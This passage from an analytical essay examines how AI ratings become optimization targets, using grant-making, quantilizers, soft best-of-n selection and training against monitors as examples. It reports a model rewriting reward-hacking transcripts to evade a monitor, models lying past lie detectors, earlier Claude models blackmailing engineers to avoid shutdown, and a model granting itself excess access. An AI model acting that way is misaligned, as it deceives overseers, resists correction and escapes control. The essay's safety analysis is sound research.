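People do have a reason to let their searches accumulate. Gwern notes that methods which use earlier results to decide what to try next often beat methods that fix everything in advance. A medical trial that is allowed to stop once its results are clear can need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would. An applicant who learns from each rating has the same advantage over one who doesn't. The premise is false as a general law, but many people who use ratings would benefit from letting their searches accumulate.

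### Discarding failures or training against the test

A test can have a large effect for a long time without losing its value, as long as people use it only to discard candidates. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarizes an example that Matt MacDermott proposed in March 2025. A developer has many ideas for training an AI, and 10% of them would produce an aligned AI, one that does what people intend. A test classifies both aligned and misaligned AIs correctly 90% of the time. However, a misaligned AI that fails the test needs only a small change to pass it while staying misaligned.

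The developer could train an AI from one idea, run the test at the end, and if the AI fails, discard it and try another idea. Of every hundred AIs, 18 would pass, nine of them aligned and nine misaligned. An AI that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, and finding one that passes takes about 5.6 tries on average. The developer could instead penalize the AI during training whenever it fails. Because passing takes only a small change, training would probably make that change without changing anything else. Almost every AI would then pass, and the chance that one is aligned would still be about 10%.

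Discarding the candidates that fail is selection on a rating, and it has large consequences here. But it applies only 1.7 nats of pressure (the natural logarithm of 1/0.18), however many candidates the developer discards, because a candidate only has to pass, not score as high as possible. This is a counterexample to the claim that consequential use must end in strong collapse. It would stop being one if the developer studied which AIs failed and designed the next to avoid those results, because that would be adaptive querying again.

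Bayes' rule gives the general result. With A for "aligned" and T for "passes the test",

odds(A | T) = odds(A) × P(T | A) / P(T | not A).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a pass should change the developer's odds. In MacDermott's example, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so the odds after a pass are even.

The formula also shows why a blanket rule against training on a test is flawed. Training changes both factors, and it can improve the starting odds by more than it damages the ratio. That might happen if the penalty applies early, while the AI is too weak to fake passing the test, and if the values it acquires at that stage tend to last. The table gives some possibilities, with invented figures in the two rows where training improves the candidates.

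| What the developer does | Aligned before the final test | Likelihood ratio | Aligned after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discards failures | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Trains on the test, which only teaches AIs to pass | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Trains on the test, which improves AIs and ruins the test | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| Trains on the test, which improves AIs and weakens the test | 40% | 3 | 67% |
| Discards failures when few AIs are aligned and the test is poor | 1% | 2 | 2% |

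Training could even push the ratio below 1 if misaligned AIs learned to pass more reliably than aligned ones. Choosing an AI because it passed would then be worse than taking the first one trained. Discarding failures is safer, but it can still leave a high risk of misalignment. In the last row, only 1% of candidates are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, so a developer who discards failures still ends up with a misaligned AI 98% of the time.

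MacDermott's figure of 50% also assumes that the training ideas succeed or fail independently, but real ones often come from the same people and use similar methods. In the extreme case, either all of the ideas work (a 10% chance) or none do (90%). If the first AI passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, and if the third is the first to pass, it is about 1%. Each failure is evidence that none of the ideas work, so if a developer keeps going after failures until an AI passes, that AI is much less likely to be aligned than the 50% figure implies.

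*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends that developers train on some measures of good behaviour and hold others back, preferably choosing measures that fail in different ways. Developers already train on imperfect measures, it argues, but a measure is much more informative at the end if it was kept out of training. The essay cites experiments by the research group FAR, which trained language models with the help of lie detectors that read the models' internal activity. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained by reinforcement learning learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. Training against a measure can therefore produce either good behaviour or only the appearance of it, depending partly on how good the measure was.

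The foundation can do the equivalent of discarding failures by rating finished proposals from applicants who have never seen a rating, and rejecting those below a fixed mark. A proposal that passes is then as likely to be good as the model's past accuracy implies. Once applicants learn the mark and the ratings, passing gives the trustees weaker evidence that a proposal is good, although the proposals may have improved.

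### Does enough selection always exploit the errors?

Even unlimited selection does no harm if large errors are rare enough compared with real merit, as in the earlier example where half of any lead in the ratings is real. The strongest support for the fifth premise is the catastrophe theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. An agent capable enough for the theorem to apply would do better to ignore the proxy and act without any information about what people want. But under Goldilocks' Law, from the same paper, weaker optimizers may still do some good, so the theorem supports the premise only for uses that have already become extreme.

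Neth identifies more ordinary conditions for harm. He starts from a theorem by other researchers, which shows that when resources are limited, maximizing a measure that leaves something out eventually drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level. A university department that maximizes its number of publications, for example, will end up publishing many variations on the same paper. This leaves the world worse than it is today if some omitted good is now above its minimum and every possible world with that good at its minimum is worse than the present one. Neth finds this plausible, since most of what people value already exists to some degree. He stresses that the result describes only the long run and does not show how soon the harm begins.

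The theorem covers measures that omit something. A value model may instead count everything but weight some things too heavily, which is much less dangerous. In Neth's example from the first section, value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and resources allow x units of happiness and y of beauty as long as 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The world starts with three units of each. The table shows where the world ends up if someone maximizes a measure that weights happiness more than beauty.

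| Weight on happiness, compared with beauty | Happiness | Beauty | Total value (6 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Twice as much | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| Four times as much | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Ten times as much | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| Beauty doesn't count | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

A measure that counts happiness double is badly wrong, but maximizing it completely still improves the world. The result is worse than the starting point only when the weight on happiness is more than four times too high. This is because each additional unit of happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last, so even by a biased measure, further gains in happiness eventually stop being worth the beauty lost.

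A language model can list most of the considerations that philosophers raise, which suggests that it omits few kinds of value and mostly gets the weights wrong, though this is an empirical question. But the model can consider only what the proposal tells it. If an applicant treats its staff badly and doesn't mention it, the rating won't reflect it, and heavy selection would favour charities that save money in ways no proposal describes. A model can also misjudge how much of something a proposal offers, as it does with the slick proposals, and then the diminishing returns in the table provide no protection.

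### Wanting the outcome or wanting the rating

An AI can use ratings to choose between plans without aiming for high ratings. For example, suppose two AI agents that plan water projects consult the same value model. One aims to provide villages with clean water and treats the rating as evidence about which plan will do that, while the other aims to produce plans that the model rates highly. In ordinary cases, they might submit the same plan.

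The two agents respond differently when they discover that the model overrates plans with letters of support. The first trusts the rating less when a plan includes such letters, while the second has a reason to add them to its plans. The second agent is always looking for the model's errors, because a plan the model overrates satisfies it as well as a good plan does. A better model would make the errors harder to find, but the agent would keep looking, even if the rating estimated idealized approval perfectly on every plan anyone had tested.

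The first agent will make mistakes too. If it compared a trillion plans and took the one that looked best, it would also be subject to the optimizer's curse. But it can foresee that the winner would probably be a plan it had misjudged, so it has a reason not to choose that way. It might instead consider a few sensible plans and carry out the best of them.

One objection is that this difference shrinks when an agent faces a new situation. The agent can't copy what people did before, because nobody has faced that situation, and it may not be able to learn by trial and error. It has to predict the results of each plan and evaluate them. Whatever method of evaluation it uses, it then picks plans that score well, including plans that score well only because the evaluation is wrong. A program that plays Go can search like this safely because the rules define exactly who has won, but an agent that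 cares about clean water has only its own learned sense of what counts as success.

The objection is correct that an agent can care about the outcome and still select plans because of errors in their ratings. But this agent still differs from one that seeks high ratings. If it encounters errors only by accident, it does so about as often as they occur among the plans it considers, so a rare flaw seldom matters. An agent that seeks high ratings can search for the flaw, so the flaw's rarity no longer protects it.

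Training an AI on ratings changes its behaviour, but the AI may or may not come to want the reward. The training can do damage even if it doesn't. In Wang's experiment, wrong answers became more common simply because the judge accepted them.

The distinction also applies to people. Trustees who want to make good grants will discount the model's rating once they learn that support letters inflate it, which makes their use of the model safer. An applicant who wants a grant and learns the same thing will collect letters, so the applicant's use becomes more harmful.

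### When the argument holds

For advice to collapse in the strong sense, the last two premises have to be true of the same process. Selection can accumulate harmlessly, as when applicants learn from the ratings to write clearer budgets and the trustees then understand the projects better. Errors can also do damage without accumulation. For example, a foundation that chooses among nineteen proposals when 2% are slick does worse than chance in its first round. For the collapse that the argument describes, later options must build on earlier results faster than people forget them, and the search must lead towards something the model badly overrates or cannot detect. Applicants who share templates can meet both conditions, but a foundation that compares a few unrelated proposals and keeps its ratings private meets neither, unless the model's errors are already common.

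A defender of the argument could claim only that most uses will end as optimization, rather than that every use must. Gwern offers some evidence from the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 they increasingly won by exploiting the opposing human's mistakes. Chess players could see that their own contributions were losing games. Trustees would also be tempted to hand over their decisions, because it saves time, but nobody could show them whether their overrides made the grants better or worse.

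Over a long period, even a slight temptation is enough to turn advice into optimization. If a foundation has a 5% chance each year of starting to let ratings shape later proposals, and never stops once it has started, the chance that it has started is 40% after ten years and 64% after twenty. If instead half of the foundations doing this notice and stop each year, the share doing it levels off at about 9%.

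## What keeps advice separate from optimization, and at what cost?

How many foundations drift into optimizing depends on how easily they start and how soon they notice. Most safeguards make starting harder by blocking one of the four routes, which usually means losing part of the benefit of consulting the ratings.

### Choosing less sharply

The simplest change is to stop always funding the top-rated proposal. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a rule that still rates n options once each, but makes the higher-rated ones more likely to win instead of certain to. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, write the chance of picking option i, with rating rᵢ, as

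exp(λrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λrⱼ).

When λ is zero, every option has the same chance of being chosen. As λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. The table applies the rule to a hundred proposals in the example where 2% are slick.

| λ | Chance of funding a slick proposal | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 21% | 0.79 |
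| 200 | 59% | 0.61 |
| Always the top-rated | 87% | 0.47 |

The best result, 0.86, is slightly above ordinary best-of-n's peak of 0.84. Softening works well here because the model rates strong proposals 0.14 above middling ones but slick proposals only 0.02 above strong ones, so a moderate λ favors strong proposals over middling ones while giving slick proposals little advantage over strong ones. If the model rated slick proposals at 0.90 instead of 0.64, the best λ would give only about 0.76, barely better than choosing at random. Khalaf and colleagues convert ratings to percentiles first, which limits how far one proposal's score can exceed another's. The best λ then gives about 0.82 in both versions of the example.

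The HedgeTune algorithm searches for the right λ using a sample of options with both ratings and true scores. Raising λ helps as long as higher ratings still tend to go with higher true scores among the options the rule is likely to pick, so HedgeTune looks for the λ at which the covariance between ratings and true scores reaches zero.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, they generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the rating equal to the true score except at the very top, where a higher rating meant a lower true score. Even when only the top 5% of answers were misrated this way, the tuned rule achieved a true score about 10% higher than best-of-n once n reached about 50. The second test followed Gao's design, using small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with noise in a quarter of the labels in some runs. Where the true score under best-of-n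 rose and then fell, tuning λ reached the peak and avoided the decline. Where a small model's ratings conflicted with the true score from the start, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the ratings.

Their paper also has a theorem that the true score under best-of-n has at most one turning point, which would make the peak easy to find. The theorem is stated for any pattern of true scores, which is too strong. Suppose the top 0.01% of ratings go to brilliant proposals worth 1, and the rest of the top 2% go to slick ones. The average grant is then worth 0.84 at n = 4, 0.47 at n = 100 and nearly 1 at n = 100,000. A foundation that tuned on small samples would probably stop at the first peak, which is at least the safer mistake.

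The main difficulty is obtaining the calibration sample. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger judge where true scores are unavailable, but for idealized approval that judge may share the value model's blind spots. The budget cap that Gui and colleagues tested also needs some measure of the truth.

Another approach is to distrust ratings of unusual options. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network does this poorly on answers unlike those it has seen, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the rating. On school mathematics with 512 candidate answers, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. On two other sets of problems, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model did even better, so much of the benefit there came from favoring typical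 answers, not from using the ratings better. A foundation that used this method would penalize original projects. It might also fail to penalize slick proposals, since typical proposals are written in polished, conventional prose too.

*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) found that when the reward model was imperfect, sampling answers from a softened distribution worked better than searching for the highest-scoring one.

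### Drawing lots among the best

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposed the quantilizer, which starts from a base distribution of options, such as the things a person might ordinarily do, ranks them by rating, and picks at random from the top fraction q. It needs no calibration sample. The foundation that rejected the bottom half of its proposals and chose at random from the rest was a quantilizer with q = 0.5.

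No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If c(x) is the hidden cost of option x, and no cost is negative, then

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

According to MIRI, the expected harm from picking at random from the top 10% is at most ten times that of picking from the base distribution, and for the top 1% it is at most a hundred times. Suppose one ordinary proposal in 10,000 would cause $1 million of damage that the model can't detect. The expected damage per grant is $100 for a random choice from all ordinary proposals and at most $1,000 for a random choice from the top tenth.

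Best-of-ten has the same limit, since it makes no option more than ten times as likely. But its pick averages the 91st percentile of ratings, while a draw from the top tenth averages the 95th. Taylor proved that quantilizing gets the highest ratings possible for a given limit. In the slick example, drawing from the ten best-rated of a hundred proposals gives an average true value of 0.80, compared with 0.47 for always taking the top-rated one.

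The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If applicants learn the slick style and one proposal in fifty becomes slick, the upper limit on the chance of choosing a slick one rises to ten times that, or one in five. The guarantee also weakens when choices build on one another. Three successive draws from the top tenth can make a particular sequence of actions a thousand times as likely as under the base distribution, and MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

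Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee also depends on whether the ratings are too high or too low. Quantilizing offers the best guarantee if ratings can be too high by any amount but too low by only a little. If they can be wrong by any amount in both directions, only imitating the base distribution offers a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from human play in three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward, and a system trained on that score fell over. Quantilizers beat optimizers trained on the scores in all three tasks. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two tasks and clearly better only in the robot task, with q = 0.01. So most of the protection came from staying close to what people do,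 and the scores added little.

The trustees could adopt the method now by drawing lots, although they would have to explain to some applicants why a lower-rated project won. For an AI with an open-ended range of actions, training a quantilizer is still an unsolved problem, according to a discussion in Forethought's newsletter.

### Limiting what applicants can learn

Softened choice does not stop applicants from revising against the ratings. Giving them coarser answers helps only if they also get few answers. An applicant who gets k pass-or-fail answers can end up with at most 2ᵏ different final drafts, because there are only 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers. Suppose one style in 16,384 is slick and the applicant has no idea which. With three answers, the chance that the final draft is slick is at most about 1 in 2,000. Fourteen answers allow 16,384 different drafts, so the limit no longer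 guarantees anything. The Ladder, which reports only clear improvements, similarly reduces what each submission reveals. Either limit fails if people pool their answers, as a consultant could by combining three from each of five clients.

An April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview provides some evidence that the number of attempts matters. Anthropic took transcripts in which its monitor reliably caught reward hacking and had the model rewrite them to look innocent. With one attempt, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack still triggered a severe warning. When the model had up to 50 attempts over ten rounds and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks no longer triggered a severe warning. The second condition allowed both more attempts and more feedback, so the test can't separate their effects.

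Pass-or-fail feedback hurts honest applicants, because a charity that learns only that its draft failed can't tell whether to fix its budget or its grammar. The foundation could have its staff explain the problems instead, which would take time but wouldn't reveal what the model scores highly.

It could also keep a second evaluator that no applicant, drafting tool or trustee uses to choose anything. Applicants couldn't tailor drafts to its ratings because nobody would see them. But a second language model may share the first one's mistakes, as gpt-oss-120b did with the judges it had helped to train. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about Anthropic's own safety tests, because the evaluators come largely from the same family of models and may agree because they share assumptions. A panel of people who never see the ratings would be more independent,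 but they could read only a fraction of the proposals.

### Keeping ratings out of training

The software firm in the earlier example could delete the ratings from its log before using the log to train anything. This would stop the ratings from influencing training directly, but if the log contains the drafts that charities chose to submit after seeing the ratings, the ratings still affected which drafts it contains. To avoid this, the firm would have to train on drafts written before anyone saw a rating, and give up an easily collected signal that its competitors might use.

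AI companies face the same problem with their safety tests, and Anthropic's risk report describes how the company tries to keep testing separate from training. It puts distinctive strings of text in public test sets so that it can find those sets and exclude them from training data. It does not train directly on the results of its audits, or on the monitors that watch its models during training and in use. When an audit or monitor finds a problem, staff build a separate, simpler test that reproduces it, try out fixes on that test, and train on data that differs from both. They use the original audit as a final check.

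Developers can still weaken this separation when they act on test results. Anthropic acknowledges that the results inform training indirectly, and that frequent revision in response to a test can have the same effect as training on it. For example, when staff began using Mythos Preview, they saw it take destructive shortcuts and give itself more access than it should have. The company then added training tasks that penalized such behaviour. It developed these tasks without checking against its evaluations, and considers the risk of overfitting low.

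Even a careful developer who writes ten versions of a fix and keeps whichever does best in the audit applies up to 1.4 nats of optimization pressure, and more if each version builds on the last result. A reader on Redwood Research's blog asked whether iterating against a detector of misaligned AI differs from optimizing against it, and the reply was that the two words mean basically the same thing. Trying several plausible fixes and keeping the ones that look better is probably wiser than training directly on the detector, but it still makes the detector less reliable, potentially much less.

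Leaks also happen by accident. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the code that computed rewards access to the model's written reasoning. Anthropic wants to keep that reasoning free of training pressure so that it stays informative. OpenAI disclosed similar mistakes in May 2026, in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. It found no clear loss in its ability to monitor its models' reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an August 2026 risk report that Anthropic had one of its own models review. According to the review, a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked into training data.

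Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* shows how a withheld test can distinguish between two kinds of training that might otherwise have looked equally good. Some earlier Claude models blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training on very similar scenarios reduced the blackmail but did not improve results on a broader assessment that Anthropic had held out. Training on a small, quite different dataset, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, reduced the blackmail and also improved results on the broader assessment.

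### Deciding before seeing the rating

The best-known safeguard against deference is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design and two related ones with 199 participants. In one, people had to wait for the advice, and in the other they had to ask for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simply adding explanations did. However, participants gave the worst reviews to the designs that helped most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

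A later experiment, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), found a different drawback. It had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing to an answer seems to make people more stubborn rather than more discerning. But in the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues, some people switched to follow wrong advice even though everyone had answered before seeing it.

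Trustees who want to judge independently would therefore have to read every shortlisted proposal properly before opening the ratings, which would take up much of the time the model was supposed to save. They could do this only for large grants, or for a random tenth of decisions.

The model could also give reasons or objections instead of a score. Reasons alone are weak protection. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Objections seem more promising because trustees can check them, for example by looking at whether a budget omits insurance, which they can't do with a rating of 0.62. But an applicant can also learn from an objection exactly what to change. If a drafting tool revises each proposal until the model returns no objections, the list of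 objections becomes a target that is easier to optimize than a score.

### When the law treats a score as a decision

A foundation can adopt any of these practices, but it can't control how a thousand others use the same model. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar division of responsibility in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a score, and a bank had refused her a loan. SCHUFA said it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

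Such decisions are lawful only under certain conditions, and the person affected can usually demand human review. By this reasoning, the company behind a value model could not rely on calling it advisory if its clients nearly always followed it. But the judgment sets no threshold for how strongly clients can rely on the advice before the rule applies, and it makes the supplier answerable for how clients use the model, which only they can see. It also protects individuals, so it would cover a scholarship applicant but usually not a charity. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a decision.

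Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse the output and remain aware of automation bias. It covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but does not clearly cover grants to charities. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it for such uses, to December 2027 at the latest. Requiring awareness is also a modest safeguard, since ChatGPT's moral advice influenced people even when they knew its source.

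### How to tell whether someone is optimizing the advisor

A foundation that can't block every route can at least watch for drift. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of decisions in which the trustees fund something other than the top-rated proposal. A drop in this rate could mean that the trustees defer to the ratings more or that they agree with them more. Recording the trustees' choices before they see the ratings separates the two, as these invented figures for 100 decisions show.

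| | First choice differs from the model's | Trustees keep their first choice | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60 | 30 | 30% |
| Third year, more deference | 60 | 9 | 9% |
| Third year, more agreement | 20 | 10 | 10% |

In the second row, the trustees disagree as often as before but give way far more often. In the third, they still hold out in half of their disagreements but disagree less often, perhaps because the proposals have become clearer or because the model has gradually changed their views. Staff could help distinguish these two explanations by occasionally slipping in a test proposal with a known flaw and an inflated rating, and counting how often the trustees catch the flaw.

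Rising ratings may mean that applicants have learned what the model rates highly. The foundation should keep an archive of old proposals and re-rate it with every new version of the model. If the archive's ratings also rise, the model has changed. If they stay flat while new proposals score higher, the proposals have changed, though not necessarily for the better.

The withheld evaluator can help show which. Each round, it scores a random sample of proposals, and the foundation compares the increase in its scores with the increase in the model's ratings, measuring both in standard deviations of the first round. If the ratings have risen by 0.8 and the withheld scores by 0.5, the remaining 0.3 is specific to the model. The sample has to be random because winners tend to be overrated even when nobody is gaming the model, and more so when there are more proposals. A foundation that looked only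 at winners could therefore mistake growth in applications for gaming.

A small sample is not enough to detect a gap of 0.3. If the two evaluators' scores for the same proposal have a correlation of 0.5, comparing 100 proposals from each of two rounds gives a standard error of about 0.14, which is small enough. A human panel could read closer to 20 from each round, which raises the standard error to 0.32, so the panel would have to pool several years of results.

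The foundation must also not use the withheld scores to choose grants or adjust the model, or the scores will gradually lose their independence. One compromise is to look once a year at the overall gap, but not at the scores of individual proposals, and to replace the evaluator after any year in which the result led to a change.
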